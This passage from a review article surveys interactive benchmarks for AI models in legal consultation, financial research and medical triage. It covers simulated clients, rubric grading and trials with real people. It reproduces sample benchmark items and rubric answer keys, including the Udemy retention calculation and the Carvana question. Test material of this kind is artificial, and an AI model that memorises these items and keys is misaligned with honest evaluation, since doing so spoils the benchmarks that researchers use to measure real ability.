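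Poor questions explain only part of the remaining loss. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed three models the missing facts and had them write questions to bring them out. In a fresh session, the same models then predicted the verdicts from the resulting conversations. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557, up from 0.518 with its own unaided questions but still 0.089 below its score with the complete account. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash closed little more than a third of the gap. The conversational form may have lowered the models' accuracy, as it may have for the strong models that diagnosed from another model's interviews. The complete accounts may also contain other useful details.

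All three models did worse when the conversation contained three questions that missed the decisive facts than when they asked nothing. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.431 to 0.386.

The models also had trouble recognizing when to ask questions. When free to choose between asking and answering, Claude Opus 5 wrongly treated 16% of the incomplete accounts as complete and 39% of the complete accounts as incomplete. Needless questions waste a client's time, but a confident answer based on incomplete facts could lead the client to bring a hopeless lawsuit.

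LexPilot also reports figures for difficult simulated clients. Some gave a vague reply to the first relevant question and the full answer only if the model followed up. Others gave a wrong or incomplete answer and corrected it in their next turn.

| Model | Ordinary client | Client who answers late | Client who corrects an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.479 | 0.447 | 0.435 |
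| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.428 | 0.402 | 0.388 |

All three models did worst when the client corrected an answer, even though they did not have to notice the error themselves. These clients always end up telling the truth because their facts come from the court's findings. LexPilot therefore tests how models handle omissions, but not whether they can correct a client who remains honestly mistaken.

### J1-Envs, an earlier set of legal simulations

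*Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue et al., July 2025) introduced J1-Envs, which covers more kinds of legal work in less depth. It has 508 cases in six settings drawn from Chinese legal practice. In two settings the model answers a member of the public's questions, either on general legal topics or about a particular incident. In two more it interviews a client and drafts a complaint or a defense. In the last two it is the judge in a civil or criminal trial and must lead the other participants through the proceedings. GPT-4o played the other roles in the main experiment.

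The best of the 17 models scored below 60% overall. These are the scores of three of them for the content of their work:

| Setting and measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General legal questions, open answers | 62.7 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| Consultation on an incident, open answers | 45.1 | 49.6 | 48.3 |
| Complaint, accuracy of content | 89.9 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| Defense, accuracy of content | 84.8 | 68.8 | 47.9 |
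| Civil trial, quality of judgment | 28.5 | 21.2 | 0.8 |
| Criminal trial, correct charge | 60.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |

All three models did worse on the consultations, where they had to ask about the incident, than on general questions. The two settings use different questions, so the difference does not measure how much the models lose by having to gather the facts themselves. DeepSeek-R1 rarely got through the stages of a trial. Its very low score in court does not seem to reflect a lack of legal knowledge, since it scored best of all 17 models on general yes-or-no questions. Across the models, most failed trials ended before the judge reached the final objective, such as a judgment. An interactive score can therefore drop almost to zero because a model cannot carry out the procedure.

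GPT-4o also rated the simulated roles' behavior as more consistent than human raters did, at 90 to 94 out of 100 compared with 74 to 76, though the human raters saw fewer cases. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Simulated trials beside recordings of real ones

Neither DLawBench nor J1-Envs compares the models with practicing lawyers. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for criminal trials. In its system, SimCourt, language models play the judge, prosecutor, defense lawyer, defendant and court recorder through the five stages of a Chinese criminal trial. The models can look up laws and similar cases, and they revise their strategy after each stage.

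The team transcribed 20 trials from a public Chinese website of court videos and ran SimCourt on the same indictments and evidence. The real trials lasted 37 minutes on average. Three annotators who had passed China's national legal qualification exam read the two records of each case, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the better one on 30 aspects of the judge's and lawyers' work.

They rated the simulated prosecutor and defense lawyer above the real ones overall in all 20 cases, and the simulated judge above the real one in 19. The simulations' weakest result was for lawful questioning by the prosecutor, where they rated the simulation higher in eight cases, equal in nine and lower in three. In one case the simulated prosecutor asked the defendant leading questions, and the simulated judge failed to check the evidence properly.

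This comparison has an advantage over a pass mark because its standard is what professionals did in the same cases. But it measures how a trial reads on paper. Transcribed speech is full of hesitations and shortcuts that a language model's prose lacks, so the annotators may have been able to guess which record was real. Eloquence also counts for more on paper than it might in court. In one case about an illegally held gun, the real defense lawyer briefly agreed with the recommended ten-month sentence and asked for probation. The simulated lawyer argued at greater length for no more than six months, and Zhang and colleagues present this as the stronger defense. But the defendant had already confessed, so a short, agreeable plea may have been the better tactic.

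The team discarded votes for a draw before taking the majority, which also favors a clear winner. A single vote for the simulation could decide an aspect on which the other two annotators saw no difference.

The prison sentences provide a more objective check. On 200 other cases, SimCourt's prison terms fell in the correct legal range 88.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% without the simulated hearing. The hearing helped much more with probation decisions, which were right in 73.0% of cases with it and 50.5% without it. The exchange of arguments therefore seems to help, at least with DeepSeek-V3, the older model used for these results.

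SimCourt cannot show how well models would interview a client, because its agents start with an indictment and evidence already gathered. Recordings of real consultations could serve as a standard for client interviews. *LeCoDe* (2025) collected 3,696 consultations from livestreams on short-video platforms, averaging about 30 turns each. Even if that average counts both speakers, the lawyers had more chances to ask questions than the ten that DLawBench allows.

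## Financial research that must be traceable to its sources

Unlike the legal tests, interactive tests in finance rarely include a client to interview. They give the model a question and tools such as web search and a search of company filings. The documents are public, and the hard part is choosing among them. Before calculating anything, the model has to identify the right company, filing, period and accounting definition.

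*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about Dayforce, which sells payroll software. Its managers reported an adjusted operating profit of $410.5 million for 2024, compared with $104.1 million under standard accounting rules. The question asks whether the adjusted figure is overstated if spending on software development is a real cost. Companies can spread such spending over later years, which is called amortization. Dayforce's other filings show that the adjusted figure leaves out software amortization, so none of the cost of developing the software has been deducted. Subtracting the year's spending of $90.1 million gives $320.4 million. If amortization had already been deducted, the same subtraction would have counted part of the cost twice. A colleague who sees only "$320.4 million" cannot tell whether the analyst checked the filings.

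### The Finance Agent Benchmark

Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, built an early test of this kind. For *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) worked with people from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms to identify nine kinds of task, from looking up a figure to building a financial model. The experts wrote 537 questions, each with the documents needed, the steps to follow and the answer. The questions relied on documents from 2024 or later, which most of the models had not seen in training, and a second expert checked each question.

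The model has four tools: Google search, a search of the SEC's filings database, a tool for saving the text of a web page and a tool for reading saved text. A model grader marks the answer against a list of checks. For example, one question is how gross profit per car changed at Carvana, an online used-car dealer, between 2019 and 2024. The checks cover the two figures ($2,852 and $7,196), the annual growth rate of 20.3% and the two reasons the expert gave for the rise. Another check is for contradictions with the expert's answer. The answer must pass every check, so a model that gets every number right still fails if it explains the rise differently.

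OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 46.8%, with the nine categories weighted equally. It took about three minutes and cost $3.79 per question, while the experts took 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66, not counting review time. Bigeard and colleagues conclude that a substantial gap separates the models from human experts, but they report no accuracy for the experts. The score measures how often o3 matched a reviewed answer, and a second analyst working alone would also have failed to match some of those answers.

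Scores rose quickly after that. Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* page in May 2026 with 64.37%. Vals AI then replaced the questions with 927 harder ones and tightened the rules on rounding, which lowered scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash led the *Finance Agent v2* page in June with 57.86%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 56.31%. By 30 August the top score was 60.60%, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a guide from AllMind, which sells financial research software.

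Version 2 gives partial credit, but some checks are "dealbreakers", and an answer that fails any of them gets zero. When only perfect answers count, no model reached 46% in June. The best scores were above 70% for summarizing and comparing reported figures, but only 23% for building financial models and for working out the prices paid in past takeovers.

An example on the Vals AI page shows that the answer key can also be wrong. The question asks whether Centene, a health insurer, had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025 because it had spent too little of their premiums on care. The model answered that Centene as a whole had spent enough, but that some of its local plans had not and owed rebates. It failed the two checks that required it to say no rebate was due. The model's answer was arguably better than the key, because American law applies the spending minimum to each insurer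 state by state.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FINNEXTASSIST*, built an agent that takes filings and share prices from dedicated sources and uses ordinary code to calculate ratios and convert currencies. It scored 77.39% on the 50 public questions from version 1.1, 20.68 points above the best of the other systems they tried. The margin of error with 50 questions is about 12 points, but the lead is large enough to suggest that better tools helped.

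### BigFinanceBench and the marking of each step

BigFinanceBench grades the choices and calculations that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself, because a model can slip at the end of careful work or guess correctly. PRBench also uses expert rubrics, but its graders see only the model's reply. BigFinanceBench's graders also see the searches, the documents returned and the calculations.

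The benchmark has 928 questions written by 52 practitioners, most of them current or former investment bankers and private equity investors. A separate panel of 12 reviewers redid the calculations and checked the rubrics. Every question has a fixed date, and its rubric is a list of yes-or-no lines, each worth 1 to 10 points. The rubrics average 17 lines and total 36,241 points. Rubric writers were to include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would want it in a perfect answer, but nobody tested whether the steps met that standard.

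The model has 50 steps to search the web and SEC filings, open documents, run calculations and submit an answer. Ten models tried every question three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both graded each attempt, and the scores are the average of their grades. The rubric score is the share of available points that a model earned, averaged over the questions.

| Model | Rubric score | Correct final answers |
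|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 38.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.9% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.3% | 6.6% |

Rubric scores were 16 points higher than final-answer scores on average, because a model can do much of the work correctly and still get the answer wrong. The models rank in mostly the same order on both measures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more correct answers than Gemini 3 Flash and had a lower rubric score, possibly because it showed less of its work. Graders can only credit steps they can see.

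The graders agreed almost perfectly on which final answers were correct, with a kappa of at least 0.95 for every model, but agreed less on the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.7 graded its own answers as well as those of other models, but its scores were most clearly lenient for GPT-5.5, which it scored 5.3 points higher than Gemini did. GPT-5.5 ranks first by Claude's scores and third by Gemini's, so the tie at the top depends on averaging the two.

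### One question marked line by line

Another question is about Udemy, an online course seller whose business division sells subscriptions to companies. The task is to calculate how much the division's annual recurring revenue would grow in a year if new customers added $25 million and the retention rate matched the current rate for large customers. The retention rate is the share of existing customers' spending that remains a year later, after any upgrades and cancellations.

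The filing for the third quarter of 2025 gives recurring revenue of $527.20 million and a retention rate of 97% for large customers. The calculation, in millions of dollars, is:

- Retained revenue: 527.20 × 0.97 = 511.38
- Revenue after a year: 511.38 + 25 = 536.38
- Increase: 536.38 − 527.20 = 9.18
- Growth: 9.18 / 527.20 = 1.74%

Claude Opus 4.7 searched for these figures and found two retention rates, 97% for large customers and 93% for the whole division. It chose the correct one, opened the press release attached to the SEC filing to confirm the figures, and earned all 32 points.

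Suppose another agent follows the same method but uses 93%. It calculates retained revenue of 490.30 and next year's revenue of 515.30, so it reports a fall of 2.26% where the correct answer is a rise. A third agent makes its only mistake in the last step, where it divides the increase by next year's revenue instead of this year's and answers 1.71%. The agents would score as follows under the rubric.

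| Rubric line | Points | Uses 93% | Wrong last division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current revenue is $527.20 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large-customer retention rate is 97% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Retained revenue is current revenue × large-customer rate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Retained revenue is $511.38 million | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| New customers add $25 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Next year's revenue is retained plus new revenue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
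| Next year's revenue is $536.38 million | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The increase is $9.18 million | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Growth is 1.74% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 4 | 22 |

The $9.18 million line is worth 1 point in the paper's main text and 3 in the appendix, which records Claude's run. With 1 point, the total would be 30 instead of the stated 32.

Both agents get nothing for the final answer, but their rubric scores are 13% and 69%. The agent that used 93% made only one mistake, but it scores 13% because that mistake changes every later figure. A lenient grader might also give it the 2 points for the retained-revenue formula, for a total of 6. Many school exams would award more for a correct method applied to a wrong number. BigFinanceBench mostly can't, because a grader must be able to mark each rubric line without looking at the others. An agent that submitted 1.74% with no visible work would earn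 10 points, or 31%, and full credit for the final answer.

### Where the agents go wrong

The models in BigFinanceBench scored lowest on calculation, but a wrong input also loses calculation points, as in the Udemy example. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues therefore looked separately at attempts that had earned every point for finding figures and choosing definitions. In these attempts, nine of the ten models earned between 84% and 88% of the calculation points. The models differed much more in how often they earned every point for the earlier steps, which Claude Opus 4.7 did in 440 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 181.

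Most of the difference between strong and weak models therefore arises before the arithmetic. However, the attempts with perfect inputs probably include more of the easy questions, so 84% to 88% may overstate how well the models would calculate on the rest.

Among the better models, rubric scores were 6 to 9 points lower on questions that relied on 8-K filings, in which companies announce particular events, than on those that relied on annual reports, which follow a more standard layout. In about a third of their attempts, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash kept searching until they had used all 50 steps and never submitted an answer.

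These results do not measure gathering loss, because no model also answered the same questions with the right documents supplied. The closest evidence is the drop in GPT-5's scores on *Fin-RATE* when search software chose the passages.

### How hard the questions were meant to be

Some of the difficulty in BigFinanceBench comes from how its questions were chosen. Writers could submit a question only if both the in-house agent of Rogo, the company behind the benchmark, and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini had failed it. The best rubric score of 58.8% therefore describes performance on questions that systems of late 2025 and early 2026 had already failed, whereas an analyst's ordinary work would include many easier ones. Reviewers rejected questions that were hard only because they required many simple lookups, so the remaining ones should test judgment more than persistence.

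Rogo sells AI agents for financial research, and all seven authors worked there when they did the research. Two have since moved to OpenAI, whose models are among those tested. Rogo gains if customers believe that general-purpose models are not good enough for financial work, although its own agent had to fail these questions too. Rogo has released 50 questions with the agents' full records, so outsiders can check a sample of the marking, and keeps the rest private to limit contamination.

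No analysts took the test, so we cannot tell whether 58.8% is far below a competent analyst's score or close to it. Reviewers redid each calculation, but they revised each question with its author until the two agreed, so their work does not show how often an analyst working alone would answer correctly. The leading companies have since released stronger models.

### Correct answers without complete evidence

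*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct answer comes without supporting evidence. Finance experts wrote its 123 tasks, with separate marks for using the right source, finding the right figures and calculating the answer. One task is to find the share of American social media advertising revenue in 2025 that went to Meta's business in the United States and Canada. Naming Meta's filings and the industry report earns 20 points, and extracting the figures earns 50. The remaining 30 points are for adding Meta's four quarters to get $85.278 billion, dividing by $117.70 billion and reporting 72.45%.

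Across 15 models, 201 of 1,150 correct answers, or 17.48%, lacked some of the required evidence. The rate was 8.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The grader saw only the final response, so these answers may include some where the agent found the right document but did not cite it. A colleague checking the figure would still lack that evidence.

The best models did much better on FinFIRST than on BigFinanceBench. Claude Opus 5 met 87.59% of the criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol met every criterion on 71.54% of the tasks. These models are newer, and FinFIRST did not require that models fail a question before accepting it. The difference in results is another reason not to treat a single low score as a measure of AI's general ability in finance.

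### Tests that professionals also took

FinSearchComp, first released in September 2025, does have scores from professionals. For *FINSEARCHCOMP*, Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) recruited 70 finance experts to write and check 635 questions, and 50 others to answer them using search tools. Some questions ask for current data, such as IBM's latest closing price, and some for a single past figure, such as Starbucks' total assets on 27 September 2020. Others require combining many figures, such as finding the month since 2010 in which the S&P 500 share index rose most. A model grader marks only the final answer, allowing for small differences between data sources.

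The team tested 21 models and products in August 2025 on separate sets of questions about global markets and Greater China. The table gives the experts' average scores and, for each type of question, the score of the model that did best.

| Type of question | Experts, global | Best model, global | Experts, Greater China | Best model, Greater China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current data | 100 | 87.3 | 100 | 88.3 |
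| Single past figure | 73.3 | 68.1 | 81.1 | 73.0 |
| Complex investigation | 51.4 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 23.9 |

Grok 4 had all three of the best global scores, and on complex investigations it almost equaled the experts, who got only about half of those questions right. The experts did much better on the Chinese investigations, where the best model score fell to 23.9. An expert baseline depends on who the experts are and which sources they can use. Hu and colleagues work at ByteDance, a Chinese company, and if most of their experts knew Chinese sources best, the experts' global score of 51.4 would understate what specialists in those markets can do.

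The models' scores depended heavily on their tools. Without web search, the models scored zero or close to it on current data. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.3 on current data through one web product and 69.2 through another that had direct access to financial data. Common errors included confusing opening and closing prices, using old figures and mixing up a company's financial year with the calendar year. All these systems are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's models compare with the experts.

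Comparisons of whole research reports are less clear-cut. For *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) collected 100 reports by analysts at two financial institutions on 25 large American companies, and had four AI research products from 2025 write reports on the same companies at about the same dates. GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). In an earlier check, it had agreed with human experts on 80% of comparisons between pairs of reports. In the main comparison, analysts at one of the institutions averaged 2.84, and the best AI product, Google's Gemini, averaged 2.31.

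The same analysts forecast revenue better, with an average error of 10.6% compared with 18.7% for the best AI product. Their forecasts of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) were much worse, with an error of 51.9% compared with 9.5%. Over six months, 53.3% of the analysts' buy and sell recommendations matched the direction of the share price, compared with 76.9% for OpenAI's product. A few months of prices for 25 companies are weak evidence of skill, because a rise in the whole market makes most buy recommendations look correct.

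## Simulated patients and clients compared with real people

A language model plays the patient in Hx2Dx Arena, where it follows a script, and the client in DLawBench, where it adopts one of four manners. A good score on either test shows that the tested model can get the facts from another language model. Researchers have to test it with real people to learn whether it can also get the facts from them.

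### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine they were patients. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right next step for each. The five options were care at home, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could point to, and their combined lists became the answer key.

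In one scenario the participant is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. The cause is a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The scenario also mentions the student's degree subject and other irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each talked to a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies). The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a next step and named the conditions that had led them to it. The conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the key. Each group supplied 600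 answers.

The team also gave the models the full scenarios and the same two questions. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as those people on the next step, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which would raise a success rate of one in three to about 47%.

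The marking may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more conditions has more chances of a match. This cannot explain why the control group did better, because its members also wrote their own answers.

### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions and compared the results with what the models had done alone.

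| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second suggests that some information did not get from the person to the model. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the person never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

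Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when it worked alone but most often in conversation. The margins of error in conversation are about six percentage points, so this reversal may be due to chance.

Two participants with the hemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleeding, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. A doctor who heard the first description would probably have asked how the headache began before giving advice.

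People also left out relevant conditions that the models had named. Each model named a relevant condition in at least 65.7% of its conversations, but people included one in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. In at least 31% of conversations, therefore, the model named a relevant condition but the person's answer included none.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct, which made it hard for people to choose the right one. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some relied on the model's tone, and one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld facts to check the model's suggestions against them later.

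An interactive test in which the tested model gives the final diagnosis cannot detect this second failure. In Hx2Dx Arena, a model gets credit for a correct diagnosis whether or not a patient would have believed it.

### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios and had each model answer them. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's accuracy on the matched questions was higher than the rate at which its users named a relevant condition. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

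Some of the matched sets are very small. Only six questions covered tinnitus, so a single answer changes the score by 17 points. Noise of this kind would hide a modest correlation, but it would not produce gaps of 60 points.

The other check replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient. Its instructions, adapted from CRAFT-MD, the early comparison of written cases and interviews, were to act as someone without medical knowledge, use everyday words and not invent symptoms. The simulated patient talked to each model about each scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them and chose the right next step in 57.3%, both well above the human results.

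Simulated patients also failed on different scenarios from people. If the simulation had matched people perfectly, people would also have scored ten points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For the next step, people's scores instead rose by 2.0 to 3.3 points, depending on the model. For conditions, they fell slightly for all three models.

The result for the next step is partly explained by how little the simulated patients varied within each combination. They were right either all ten times or never in 26 of the 30 combinations, while people's scores were more spread out, so the rise for people was bound to be much smaller than ten points. The result for conditions counts more against the simulations, although each estimate comes from only ten scenarios and a moderate relationship remains possible.

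Participants took part between 21 August and 14 October 2024, and the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. All three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, which would help with the missing facts. It is less clear whether people would adopt the models' correct suggestions more often, particularly if these still come with several wrong ones.

### A later study of people with real symptoms

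Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with models from 2026. The closest later study is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which offered a medical chatbot to users of Google's Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. In it, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five versions of the chatbot, assigned at random. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already an old model when the study ended.

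The basic version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four had the model interview the user. Two of these used the standard questions that medical students learn, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and two let the model choose its own questions. A diagnosis counted as correct if the model's five suggestions included the condition that a healthcare provider had diagnosed in the participant. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the basic one, by an average of 27.57%. The versions with standard questions scored 77.51% and those with the model's own questions scored 72.07%, a difference that could be due to chance.

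This is good evidence that much of the first failure in the British trial is avoidable. It is weak evidence about the second, because Breda and colleagues graded the model's list of diagnoses rather than what participants concluded from it. The diagnoses they graded against were also reported by the participants themselves, and only 1,228 participants reported one.

### How to score a simulated user

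Bean and colleagues showed that one simulated patient was a poor substitute for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how 31 simulated users differ from people, though in customer service rather than expert work. It used τ-bench, an existing benchmark in which an agent helps airline or shop customers with requests such as booking a flight or returning an order. The agent must follow company rules, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. Normally a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the same customers in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

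They built a score for likeness to people, from 0 to 100, by averaging six parts. Four parts describe behavior in the conversation: style, how much information each message gives, how the customer handles uncertainty, and reactions when something goes wrong. Each part combines several simple measures, such as the share of messages that are polite. If the simulator's figure on a measure is M and the human figure is H, the score is:

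100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the figures for the model and for people are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so the score is 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeded with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that the simulator and people gave the agent in a survey afterwards. Zhou and colleagues collected three separate sets of human conversations and scored them against one another, because two groups of people do not behave identically. The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1.

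| Part of the score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The average weights politeness as heavily as the agent's success rate, which most users of a benchmark would care about more, so the separate scores are more useful than the average. Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 73.5 and GPT-5 at 72.4.

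The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number in the first message, while a person might only ask for help with a return. They also stayed polite and tried another approach when the agent made a mistake, while people complained. This makes the test too easy, because the agent has less to ask about and fewer misunderstandings to repair.

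Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write instructions telling the simulator to behave more like a person, and tested them with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits moved closer to those of people, but its total score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with real people.

They warn that the results may not carry over to medicine, and their participants were also playing a role. But in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in a wider range of conversations. They took 1,000 real chats on 16 subjects, including health, law and finance, and had seven simulated users pursue the same goals. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation. Simulators that relied on instructions alone wrote between 309 and 2,102 words, disclosed more about themselves and gave more positive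 feedback. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, wrote only 90 words.

### Patients who communicate badly

Researchers can also make a simulated patient difficult on purpose. For *VeriSim* (2026), Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues identified six things that make it hard for patients to describe their illness: poor memory, limited medical vocabulary, strong emotion, a rambling style, reluctance to admit something embarrassing, and fixed ideas from reading online. Each has five levels of severity. A patient with a poor memory and limited vocabulary might say that the pain began "maybe last week" when the record gives a day and a time.

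A confused simulated patient may invent symptoms, which would change the case. A second step therefore breaks every reply into separate medical claims, looks each one up in a large medical vocabulary and compares it with the patient's record. If a claim has no basis in the record, the patient model must write a new reply. The check accepts "I take my blood pressure pill" if the patient takes such a drug, but rejects a mention of a diabetes pill if the record doesn't include diabetes. The rate of invented symptoms was 24.2% without this check and 6.7% with it.

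The team ran 300 cases with seven openly available models as the doctor. Each patient had two of the six problems at a mild to fairly severe level. These are four of the models:

| Model | Clear patient | Difficult patient | Points lost | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 48.8% |
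| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 55.1% |

All seven models lost between 15 and 25 points, even though they asked more questions. In 43.6% of the failures, an irrelevant remark by the patient misled the model. For example, a patient with pneumonia might mention a family trip, and the model would pursue travel-related infections. In another 38.2%, the model did not clarify an everyday expression, such as "sugar problems" for diabetes. In the rest, the model settled on a diagnosis too early.

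The figures do not measure how much accuracy a model would lose in a real clinic. Mansouri and colleagues gave every simulated patient two problems, and the mix among real patients is different. Doctors would also do worse with patients who forget and ramble, but no doctors interviewed the simulated patients for comparison. A physician and a nurse rated the simulated patients' realism at about 4 out of 5, so the transcripts looked plausible to them. Testing the same models in conversations with real patients would be a stronger check. The seven models are also old, and stronger ones may handle difficult patients better.

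The clear and difficult versions of each patient share the same record, so the difference in accuracy comes mainly from how the patient talks. Bean and colleagues could not isolate this effect because each of their participants talked in their own way.

### A model alone and a person with a model

Another study, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), kept the questions the same and varied who was asking them. It used 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used general benchmark, on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, which are school and college subjects rather than professional work. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question alone. People recruited online answered some questions alone and others after talking to one of the models, and earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct answer. The full data set has 7,336 conversations.

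When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama on average. The gap fell to 9 points when people went straight to the model, and to 5 points when they tried the question themselves first. Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, with the person copying the question almost exactly and submitting the model's answer. People often left out facts that a problem depended on, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes for them to catch.

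In ChatBench, people who had first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after talking to a model and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. In the British medical trial, people did no better with a model than without one. The results may differ partly because the trial's control group could search the web, while people answering alone in ChatBench had to rely on what they knew.

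Chang and colleagues also tested ways to predict how well people would do with a model on each question. In one, the model answered the question alone, in its own words. In another, GPT-4o played the person, either with instructions only or after training on real conversations about 237 questions. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and people's actual accuracy on questions not used in that training.

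| Method of prediction | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated person, instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated person, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The simulated person with instructions only predicted how well real people would do less accurately than the model's own answers, which need no simulation. It rarely made the mistakes that people make, so it overestimated their performance. Training on real conversations fixed much of this, but for Llama even the trained version was only slightly better than the model's answers alone. Most medical and legal tests use the instructions-only kind of simulator, which did worst here, although theirs also have a case file and do not have to solve the problem.

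### Do consultation tests start too late?

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) argues that even interactive tests skip the first and riskiest part of a consultation. Test cases usually open with a clear complaint, while real people may open with a vague message or a wrong explanation of their problem. A model that accepts the wrong explanation may give harmful advice before it has found out what the problem is.

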